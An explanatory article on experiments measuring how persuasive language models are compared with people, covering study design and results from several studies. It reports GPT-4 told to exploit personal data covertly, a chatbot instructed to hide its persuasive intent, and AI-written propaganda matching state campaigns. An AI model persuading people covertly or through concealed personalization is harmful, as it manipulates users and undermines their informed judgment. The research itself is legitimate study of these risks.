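# Experiments comparing the persuasiveness of language models and people

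## How experiments measure persuasion by people and by machines

Large language models are AI systems that respond to text with text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines persuasion roughly as a deliberate attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. Political campaigns, charities and advertisers pay people to do this. A model that was equally persuasive could do the work more cheaply and talk to far more people at once. Researchers have therefore run dozens of experiments since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to measure how persuasive the models are, and many have compared them with people.

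In most of these experiments, a persuader, either a person or a model, tries to change the opinion of a persuadee, usually a paid participant in an online survey. The persuadee states that opinion before and after the attempt.

### Random assignment and the control group

Researchers randomly assign each persuadee to a persuader. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, random assignment is what allows them to interpret a difference between groups as a causal effect. If persuadees chose for themselves, people who already liked chatbots might pick the AI, and the groups' opinions might differ afterwards because the groups contained different kinds of people. With random assignment and enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, patience and every other trait.

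Researchers then ask how much each persuadee agrees with a statement, commonly on a scale from 0 to 100. One point on that scale is one percentage point (pp).

The change from a participant's first rating to the second can reflect more than the persuader's effect. According to *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, some participants stick to their first answer because they like to appear consistent, while others suspect that a repeated question calls for a new answer and try to please the experimenter. To account for this, researchers can have a control group answer the same two questions without meeting anyone who argues for the position. The control group's second rating indicates where opinion would have gone without a persuader. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average second rating of the people who met a persuader and that of the control group.

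In an experiment on conversations, the control group can be given a conversation about something else. If its members just waited, they would differ from the other groups in more than persuasion, because the others would have spent ten minutes typing to a stranger or a machine and might be bored, flattered or tired. *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) calls the influence of such incidental features "nonspecific effects" and compares the remedy to a placebo in medicine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject, and the control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) talked to a chatbot about travel. For written messages, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) gave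 its control group neutral texts on irrelevant topics, such as the history of skiing. A control conversation also helps to keep the groups comparable if some people quit, since people who dislike chatting online will dislike it in every group.

People who discuss a policy for ten minutes also think about it for ten minutes, and may talk themselves into a new view. An unrelated chat does not control for this. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations about feminism, therefore used a control in which participants recorded their own views on the subject, with no AI involved. The two controls isolate slightly different effects, so results measured against one are not strictly comparable with results measured against the other.

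### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to cars". Researchers randomly divide them into three groups of 400. One group chats about holidays, one chats with a human persuader who favours the ban, and one chats with an AI that favours it. Then everyone rates the statement again.

| Group (invented data) | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
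|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 51 | – |
| Human persuader | 50 | 57 | 57 − 51 = 6 pp |
| AI persuader | 50 | 59 | 59 − 51 = 8 pp |

A before-and-after comparison alone would have put the AI's effect at 9 points, but the control group, which had talked about holidays, also moved by 1 point. The AI's advantage over the human is 8 − 6 = 2 pp. The control group's average cancels out of that difference, but it does affect the ratio of the two effects. If the control group had ended at 53, the effects would have been 4 pp for the human and 6 pp for the AI, and the AI would have looked 50% more persuasive instead of 33%. Claims that one persuader is "twice as effective" as another therefore depend on the choice of control.

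Another 1,200 people would have produced slightly different averages. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval (CI), a range computed so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Its width depends on the number of persuadees and on how much they vary. Say that the individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the average, of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then 20 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 1.4 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 2.8 points, to either side. That gives:

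- human against control: 6 pp, 95% CI 3.2 to 8.8
- AI against control: 8 pp, 95% CI 5.2 to 10.8
- AI against human: 2 pp, 95% CI −0.8 to 4.8

A difference is usually called statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. The AI and the human each changed opinions significantly, but the difference between them is not significant. This does not show that they were equally persuasive.

The data do not support that. The interval includes a small human advantage, but also an AI advantage of 4.8 pp, which would be more than half as large as the human's entire effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, repeats the warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. With the same persuaders and the same 2-point gap, but 1,600 people in each group instead of 400, the interval would have run from 0.6 to 3.4, and the summary would have reported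 that the AI was more persuasive.

Showing that two persuaders are equally effective requires a different test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, asks researchers to name the smallest difference they would care about and then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. Suppose the researchers in the example care about differences of 3 pp or more. The standard version of the test uses a 90% interval, which here runs from −0.3 to 4.3 pp, so it doesn't rule out an advantage above 3 pp. If they had found a gap of 0.5 pp with 1,600 people in each group, the 90% interval would run from −0.7 to 1.7 pp, and they could reasonably call the two persuaders equivalent for practical purposes.

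The rating before the conversation also makes the estimate more precise, because people who agreed strongly at the start tend to agree strongly at the end. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, the variance of the changes is 2σ²(1 − *r*), where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and *r* is the correlation between first and second ratings. If σ is 30 and *r* is 0.78, the changes have a standard deviation of about 20, as in the example. With only the second ratings, the standard deviation would be 30, and researchers would need roughly 900 people per group to get an interval of the same width. Bai and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues instead use regression for the same purpose, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each persuader while holding the first rating constant.

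### Three ways of comparing AI with people

The human group in the example is a human arm, in which people try to persuade in the same experiment, on the same issue, with persuadees from the same pool. The experiment that compared GPT-4 with human opponents in short online debates had one. This design measures the difference between human and AI persuaders most directly, because persuadees are randomly assigned to one or the other. But the model may write longer replies, answer faster and know more facts, and an experiment that varies only the persuader cannot show which of these differences mattered. The result also holds only for the people who took part as persuaders, under the pay and preparation they received. Persuadees who know they are talking to a machine may react to that knowledge, so Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell theirs whether the partner was a person or an AI.

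Other experiments, such as the well-known dialogues in which GPT-4 argued with believers in conspiracy theories, have no human persuaders and measure only the AI's effect against a control group. To compare that effect with what people achieve, a reader must use a published benchmark, such as the typical effect of political advertisements or doorstep conversations in earlier studies. This costs little, and the benchmark can include human persuaders whom no laboratory could hire. But participants were not randomly assigned between the studies, which may also differ in topic, country, year, type of control and the time between persuasion and measurement. Any of these can change the size of an effect. For example, opinions can shift much more on a new policy, about which few people have firm views, than on abortion or gun control. *DeliberationBench* removes one such difference by reusing the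 topics and proposals of earlier Deliberative Polls, events at which a sample of citizens discusses policy and gives opinions before and after. The participants and the setting still differ. Benchmarks of this kind can show whether an AI's effect is large or small by familiar standards, but they are poor evidence for a gap of a few points between AI and people.

Another design keeps the text the same and changes only what readers are told about its author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave each participant one message by GPT-4o about an assigned policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing, so any difference between the groups must come from the label. They also asked participants afterwards who they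 thought the author was, because the design only works if people believe the label. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, examine the effect of the perceived source in conversations.

Gallegos and colleagues tested whether readers discount an argument because they think a machine produced it, which matters for laws that require AI labels. Their experiment cannot show whether people argue better or worse than GPT-4o, because no human wrote any of the persuasive text. The researchers planned for 1,500 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI label and the human label if one existed. They acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller difference.

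### Opinions, actions and ratings

Most of the experiments measure opinion change. People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, and someone may agree more with a cause and still do nothing for it. Some researchers therefore measure behaviour. In one of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children. The money was real, though the researchers point out that £1 is a low stake. Statements of intention, such as a promise to donate or to vote, lie between opinion and action.

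Researchers also ask people to rate how convincing a text or conversation partner seemed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, used a single rating from 1 to 7 as its main outcome and calculated attitude change separately. Noels and colleagues class such ratings as proxies because they suggest persuasion but do not prove that anyone's opinion changed. A reader can admire an argument without changing their mind, or be persuaded by a fact in an argument they found clumsy.

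Researchers disagree about how useful such ratings are. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), defends them on the ground that people who find a message effective also tend to hold attitudes closer to it. But that pattern across people doesn't establish which of two messages persuades more, which is what a comparison of AI with human writers needs to measure. In an invented example, three readers rate text A 4, 5 and 6, and their opinions move by 2, 4 and 6 points. Three others rate text B 3, 4 and 5, and move by 3, 5 and 7 points. Within each group, the readers who gave higher ratings moved further. Yet text A has the higher average rating (5 against 4), while text B changed opinions more on average (5 points against 4). If an AI wrote A and a person wrote B, judging by ratings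 would wrongly suggest that the AI was more persuasive. A study that collects only ratings can show which texts people find persuasive, but its result should not be grouped with measured changes in opinion.

### Static messages, dialogues and the choice of human baseline

A static message is a fixed text, such as a short essay or a campaign email, that the persuadee reads but cannot reply to. In a dialogue, the persuader responds to the persuadee over several turns. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested both formats with AI. A persuader in a dialogue can address a particular person's objections, but dialogues also tend to last longer and contain more text, so a difference in persuasiveness between the formats may not be due to the interaction.

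Dialogues are harder to run with human persuaders, who have to be online when a persuadee arrives. One persuader also usually holds many conversations. A hundred conversations with the same gifted talker mostly measure that talker's skill rather than people's in general, so the number of persuaders matters as well as the number of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues include each persuader's individual tendency in their statistical model for this reason.

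A finding that AI is more persuasive than humans is hard to interpret without knowing which humans it was compared with. In many experiments they are lay persuaders, typically online survey workers with modest pay and no training in argument, who may never have attempted the task before. Expert persuaders, such as champion debaters or professional canvassers, set a harder standard, though their expertise may not carry over to another format. For example, a canvasser who is persuasive in person may type slowly.

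### Odds ratios and preregistration

Some experiments record only whether a persuadee moved towards the persuader's side, and report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the share of people for whom it happens divided by the share for whom it does not. If 50% of persuadees move towards an AI and 40% towards a human (again invented numbers), the odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and the odds ratio, the first divided by the second, is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so a result is not statistically significant if its confidence interval includes 1. In this example, 25% more people moved towards the AI than towards the human, or 10 more in every hundred, so an odds ratio of 1.5 does not mean that 50% more people moved.

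Many of the experiments are also preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. Researchers who see the results before deciding which issues to pool, whom to exclude and which outcome to put first can find a significant difference somewhere by luck. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) even preregistered its rule for when to stop recruiting. Preregistration may not cover a whole study. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments, but not the survey they ran months later to check how much of the persuasion had lasted.

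## AI-written political messages against messages written by people

Many of the earliest comparisons of AI and human persuaders used static messages. A researcher can collect texts from people, generate a matching set with a model and show each reader one at random. Bai and colleagues did this in a study that first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In November and December 2022, they ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans. Two of the experiments compared AI messages with human ones.

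### GPT-3 against paid survey workers

In the first experiment, the messages argued for a total ban on smoking in public places. The human writers came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and had to already support the ban, with a rating of at least 60 out of 100. The researchers told both the writers and the model to try their best to write a persuasive message of about 200 words, and promised $100 to the human writer of the most persuasive message. They collected 50 messages from people and 50 from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The second experiment repeated the procedure with the newer GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons, which divides Americans more sharply.

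Another group of participants read AI messages that people had selected. For each policy, 300 supporters each read five AI messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. Bai and colleagues call this the human-in-the-loop condition. A campaign office might use a model in a similar way, generating several messages and keeping the best.

The third experiment included no messages written by people. It measured only how much GPT-3.5's messages changed opinions on four other policies: a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

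Readers rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading. In the first two experiments, the researchers left out people who started above 95, since their ratings could hardly rise.

| Persuasive effect in pp (95% CI) | Smoking ban (1,203 people) | Assault weapons ban (2,016) | Four other policies (1,610) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI messages | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
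| Human messages | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | – |
| AI messages chosen by people | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | – |

The AI messages changed opinions in all three experiments, and the human messages did about as well. The difference between their effects (AI minus human) was 0.26 percentage points on smoking (95% CI −1.60 to 2.12) and −0.52 points on assault weapons (−1.74 to 0.70), neither of which is significant. Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. The hypothesis of no difference fitted about 25 times better than the hypothesis of some difference on smoking and about 23 times better on assault weapons, though such figures depend on how large a difference the second hypothesis assumes.

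The average of the two differences, weighted by their precision, is about −0.3 pp, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.3 to 0.7. That interval is narrow in absolute terms, but the human messages moved people by only 2 or 3 points, so the data are consistent with AI messages being anywhere from about half as persuasive as the human ones to about a quarter more persuasive. Narrowing the range requires more experiments, and *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pools a number of them.

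Human selection may have made the AI messages more persuasive. Across both policies, the selected messages outperformed the unselected ones by 0.94 percentage points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88 that just includes zero. A one-point gain would be substantial next to an effect of 2 to 4 points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

The AI messages were also longer, although people and models received the same instructions. They averaged 189 words on smoking and 285 on assault weapons, against 158 and 242 for the human messages. The experiment therefore compares what people and models wrote when asked, and cannot show which would be more persuasive at equal length.

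In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, both the AI and the human messages persuaded Democrats more than Republicans. The effect was about 5 points larger among the strongest Democrats than among the strongest Republicans for the AI messages, and about 4 points larger for the human messages.

### How readers described the authors

In the second experiment, the researchers asked readers who had most likely written the message. Only 5.6% of those who read an AI text chose "an artificial intelligence program", as did 5.3% of those who read a human text. ChatGPT had been public for a few weeks at most, and few people would have expected a machine to write a political argument.

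On scales from 0 to 100, readers nevertheless rated AI authors as better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5) and less angry (7.3) than human authors. They rated human authors as more given to storytelling, by 9.4 points, and somewhat more unique, though the difference in uniqueness became marginal once the researchers corrected for the number of traits tested. AI and human authors scored about the same on warmth, morality, authenticity and creativity.

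Word counts fit these impressions. Words such as "I" made up 0.66% of the human texts and 0.01% of the AI texts. The AI texts used "we" and longer words more often. A survey worker could write about a relative who smoked, for instance, while GPT-3 mostly gave reasons and evidence in an even tone.

Bai and colleagues suggest that AI and human messages may have persuaded readers in partly different ways, with AI messages relying on facts, logic and calm and human messages on originality. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they warn that this type of analysis cannot establish causes. Readers described each message's author after reading it, so those already convinced by the message may have judged its logic more generously. An experiment could test this by adding a personal story to an AI message and leaving the rest unchanged.

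### Political consultants as opponents

Survey workers may be easy to beat. The writers of 50 messages competed for a single $100 prize, an average of about $2 each. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that political consultants or professional campaigners might have written more persuasive messages.

There are also reasons to doubt that professionals would do much better. The lay writers' messages had about as much effect as those in earlier research on political persuasion, where most effects are small. Bai and colleagues also cite a study in which political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public. If practitioners can't tell which of two texts works better, their experience may not make a single short message much more persuasive.

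Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, replaced the lay writers with people who had experience in political messaging strategy. Eight consultants from US political consulting firms wrote 18 messages in total. They received nearly the same request as Bai's survey workers, which was to write a message of less than 200 words that would persuade a reader to agree with a given position. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, received a similar request, with a target of 187 words to match the average human message.

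The messages argued for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The researchers tested them in late 2023 on 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. Each participant read one message on each issue, all from the same type of author. A control group read nothing. The analysis compared opinions after reading and adjusted for party. It did not adjust for opinions before reading, which made Bai's estimates more precise.

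The study also tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it wrote as a partisan Democrat or Republican. When it wrote as a member of the reader's own party, it was not significantly more persuasive overall than plain GPT-4, and readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

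The table shows how much more persuasive GPT-4 was than the consultants. The "own-party" column covers readers who saw messages GPT-4 wrote as a member of their own party. *P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if GPT-4 and the consultants were equally persuasive.

| Position argued | Plain GPT-4 minus consultants, pp | Own-party GPT-4 minus consultants, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.14 (*P* = 0.002) | 6.69 (*P* < 0.001) |
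| Deportations are a good solution | 3.39 (*P* = 0.02) | 4.88 (*P* < 0.001) |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.27 (*P* < 0.001) | 5.94 (*P* < 0.001) |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.86 (*P* = 0.41) | −1.58 (*P* = 0.12) |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.07 (*P* = 0.95) | −1.13 (*P* = 0.18) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.49 (*P* = 0.35) | 1.15 (*P* = 0.49) |

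The first three positions are right-wing in American politics and the last three are left-wing. Plain GPT-4's advantage averages 4.6 pp on the right-wing positions and 0.8 pp on the left-wing ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. So in half of their messages, the consultants had to argue for a position their party opposes.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into those messages and found that they were about as long as the others. But length is a weak measure of effort, and a writer may try hard and still misjudge what appeals to the other side. The left-wing positions are the fairer test because the consultants were arguing for their own side, and GPT-4 was about level with them there. The *P* values imply 95% intervals of roughly ±2 points for elections and deportations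 and ±3 points for vaccine mandates, so the consultants could still have had a modest advantage.

The study therefore answers the objection only in part. It had no lay writers, so it cannot show that these consultants were any better than Prolific workers. Each position had only three human-written texts, so a single weak message makes up a third of the human average. The researchers add that consultants may be more used to slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than to messages of 8 to 12 sentences. In practice, consultants may also work in groups and spend weeks on a text. The researchers preregistered the comparison between the consultants and GPT-4 with own-party role-play, but not the one with plain GPT-4. The results make it unlikely that GPT-4 can match only amateurs when people write short messages on their own, but they don't show how it would compare with messages that a campaign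 team drafts, tests and revises.

### Real propaganda and the effect of human editing

Experiments can also use texts that experienced writers have already published. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, used six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. The campaigns were probably aligned with those states. Goldstein's team summarized each article in a thesis statement, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Some of the theses were false and others were debatable.

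For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as models of style and structure. GPT-3 then wrote three articles per topic. In December 2021, a year before Bai's experiments, 8,221 Americans took part in a survey. They first said whether they agreed with four of the theses without reading anything about them, which provided the control data. They then read articles on the other two topics and said whether they agreed with those theses.

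| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without articles that missed the thesis | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three articles | 52.7% |

These figures are shares of people, while the 2 to 4 points in Bai's experiments are average movements on a scale, so the two can't be compared directly. The topics also differ. Far fewer Americans will have had a firm view on who controls Syria's oil, the subject of another article, than on assault weapons.

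Without help, GPT-3 was 3.9 percentage points less persuasive than the propagandists. A person read all 18 of its articles and found two that did not make the intended claim in either the title or the body. Excluding those two reduced the gap to 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

Better instructions helped about as much. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers corrected the example articles. They also gave GPT-3 a clear thesis statement of their own instead of the excerpt. With the edited prompt, GPT-3 came within 1 point of the original propaganda. Either step would take a fluent English speaker little time.

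The last row of the table, where AI seems to beat the propagandists by 5 points, is less reliable. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best of the three articles on each topic. Even if all three were equally persuasive, one would have scored highest by luck, and with a few hundred readers per article, luck could add around 2 points. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so its score could not benefit from this. A propagandist would also have to test the articles on real readers to choose this way. In Bai's experiments, people chose messages before anyone had measured the results, which is closer to what a campaign could do without testing.

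The human baseline is realistic, since covert campaigns had published these articles, but not especially demanding. Only 38.7% of respondents found the originals trustworthy, and 52.4% thought them well written. The measure may also have favoured GPT-3, because its prompt included the main point and the study then measured agreement with that point. The researchers raise this concern and, as a check, compared how credible and well written the articles seemed. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals.

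A model whose articles are only as persuasive as a propagandist's can still increase a campaign's reach if it produces more of them. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed disinformation site that adopted AI tools, found that the tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

### What happens when readers know that AI wrote the message

Readers in these experiments usually did not know who had written the text. By late 2023 they suspected AI more often but were no better at identifying it. In the study with the consultants, participants named AI as the author of AI messages a little over 22% of the time, while 25% of people who had read only human messages named AI.

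Several governments want AI-written content to carry a label, which would tell readers that AI wrote it. Whether a label also makes the text less persuasive depends on what researchers measure. Palmer and Spirling (2024) collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from crowd workers and from a language model, and asked other crowd workers to judge which were stronger. Judges who did not know who had written each argument rated the AI arguments at least as highly as the human ones, but when judges learned who had written them, they preferred the human arguments.

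Other studies had similar results. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the label presented the human as an expert. In another experiment, people liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less if they believed an AI had written them than if they believed a health authority had. But these results are ratings of the texts, not measured changes in opinion.

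Gallegos and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,601 participants who read AI messages on four policies from a persuasion test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. This figure is not comparable with Bai's because there was no control group and the researchers deliberately chose policies that people seldom discuss. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not significantly change their effect. Opinions moved 1.04 points less than with a human label (95% CI −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96).

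The second comparison is more relevant to a labelling law, since human texts would normally carry no label. Its interval rules out a loss of more than about 1.7 points, or roughly a sixth of the total shift. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so it had a chance to work. But 31% of readers who saw no label also thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure.

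Two findings suggest that a label might still matter somewhat. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, with an estimated difference of −3.13 points (−5.80 to −0.46). When the researchers excluded people who did not believe their label, the overall difference between the AI and human labels was larger, at −1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10). That analysis is harder to interpret because it removed 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike on average.

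The word "expert" in the AI label may also have reassured readers, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. A blunter label on less reliable messages might reduce their persuasiveness more.

Labels on social media posts with AI-generated pictures did reduce belief in the posts' central claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. One plausible reason is that a photograph counts as evidence because a camera recorded the scene, and the label removes that support, whereas a written argument about drug imports gives the same reasons whoever wrote it.

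Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative disclosure, using conversations rather than a fixed text. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label for AI-generated content, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for and told it to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

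Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. An equivalence test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points, the margin Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had set before the study. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said they knew they were talking to an AI. When the instructions were displayed, support rose by 6.3 points, an estimated 6.83 points less than with the AI label alone (95% CI 4.40 to 9.26).

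Participants could see the position, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of these made them wary. A human campaigner's influence might fall just as much if people could read the campaigner's instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

### How far the results apply to newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now obsolete, and GPT-4 is several generations old. In comparisons with human writers, models roughly matched lay writers by 2022 and a small group of consultants by 2023. Bai and colleagues expected their results to hold for newer models, because messages that GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt in November 2023 were linguistically similar to GPT-3's. But they did not test the newer messages on readers, and similar wording does not guarantee a similar effect.

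*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) gives a better-grounded reason to expect slow change in this format. It compared static messages from models of different sizes and found that the larger models' advantage seemed to come from completing the task, which meant writing coherently and staying on the subject. Once a model does that reliably, making it larger should add little persuasiveness. Goldstein's results fit this explanation, since GPT-3's articles were close to the human originals in persuasiveness after the two that missed their point were removed.

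A short message may also leave a stronger model few ways to use its abilities, and later experiments with stronger models have mostly used dialogues. Gallegos and colleagues used static messages written by GPT-4o, but *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations on 707 political issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used conversations, with a chatbot that ran on gpt-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model from 2026. Neither conversation study was designed to compare models with people writing fixed messages, so their results can't be used to update the comparisons from 2021 to 2023.

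## GPT-4 against human opponents in short online debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with people in short written debates, where each side could respond to the other's objections, unlike in a static message. The experiment ran 600 debates between December 2023 and April 2024. In half of them, two participants argued with each other, and in the other half, a participant argued with GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal data about the participant, to test the effect of personalization.

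### How the debates worked

The researchers recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific and paid them $3.15 each for about 16 minutes. The 300 debates with GPT-4 had one participant each, and the 300 between people had two. Nobody could take part twice, since practice would have made some debaters better than others.

Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the website matched everyone who had finished with an opponent and gave each pair a random topic, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?" It also decided at random who would argue for the proposition and who would argue against it, whatever the participants themselves believed. The debate then followed a simplified version of the format used in competitive debating:

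- **Screening (1 minute).** Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and said how much they had thought about it before. They did not yet know their side.
- **Opening (4 minutes).** Both sides set out their main arguments.
- **Rebuttal (3 minutes).** Both sides answered the other's opening.
- **Conclusion (3 minutes).** Both sides replied to the rebuttal or repeated their case.

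Afterwards, participants rated the proposition again and guessed whether they had debated a person or an AI, and only then learned the answer. Their instructions had been to persuade the opponent, not to find out whether it was human.

The 30 topics came from a pool of 60 propositions. Sixty US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, said how much they agreed with the propositions, how much they knew about them and how easy each would be to debate. The researchers dropped the ten propositions with the most one-sided answers, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the rest into three groups of ten by opinion strength, the average distance of people's answers from neutral.

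The design had 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3): a human or GPT-4 opponent, with or without personal data, on topics of low, medium or high opinion strength. Each condition had 50 debates, five on each of its 10 topics.

Opponents with personal data saw all six of the participant's survey answers. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), includes the instructions to GPT-4. The researchers told the model to use the data "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing, without mentioning the data or revealing that it had them. They also marked political orientation as important. This personalization was very simple, with no special training and no information about personality or values.

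Salvi and colleagues preregistered nine conditions, with three kinds of opponent (a human, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with personal data) at each level of opinion strength. They wrote that they might add humans with personal data on some topics if they had the resources. They ended up including these opponents on every topic and described the experiment as having 12 conditions. Their analysis of the original nine conditions gave consistent results. The change matters little for their main finding, because both groups in that comparison were part of the original plan.

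The researchers also discarded and replaced 33 debates. In 20, a participant had clearly used a language model or copied text, and in the other 13, someone had written nonsense, almost nothing or an incomplete answer. The researchers made these decisions by hand, knowing which condition each debate belonged to. If some participants used ChatGPT undetected, AI partly wrote the arguments of a few "human" opponents, which would probably have made the human and GPT-4 opponents look more alike.

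### From ratings to odds

Because participants argued different sides, the researchers converted the ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They left ratings unchanged for people who had argued against the proposition and subtracted them from 6 for people who had argued for it. For example, if someone argued for school uniforms and their rating went from 4 to 3, their converted rating would go from 2 to 3, one step towards the opponent.

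They analysed the final ratings with a partial proportional odds model. For each point *a* on the scale from 1 to 4, the model estimates the odds that a participant's final rating is above *a* rather than at or below it:

P(final rating > *a*) / P(final rating ≤ *a*)

Under the model's assumptions, a given kind of opponent multiplies these odds by the same factor at all four points. The model also adjusts for the participant's first rating, whose effect can differ from point to point. This method suits a five-step scale better than an ordinary average because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree".

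The reference group is participants who debated a human who had no personal data about them. In debates where one of two humans had such data, the analysis includes only the participant without it, who was in the same position as someone debating GPT-4. The table gives the change in odds relative to the reference group.

| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement (95% CI) | *P* |
|---|---|---|
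| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) | 0.38 |

Only GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than the human opponents. In a simpler linear regression, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60). The scale spans four points from end to end, so this is 9% of its length, or very roughly 9 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. This figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, not with a control group.

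Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without personal data as "on par" with people, but the confidence interval for its odds of persuading someone runs from about a sixth lower than a human opponent's to more than three quarters higher.

### What the 64.4% figure means

The abstract of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* also gives the main result as a percentage: when the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. This figure follows from the odds. An increase of 81.2% means an odds ratio of 1.812, and odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

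1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

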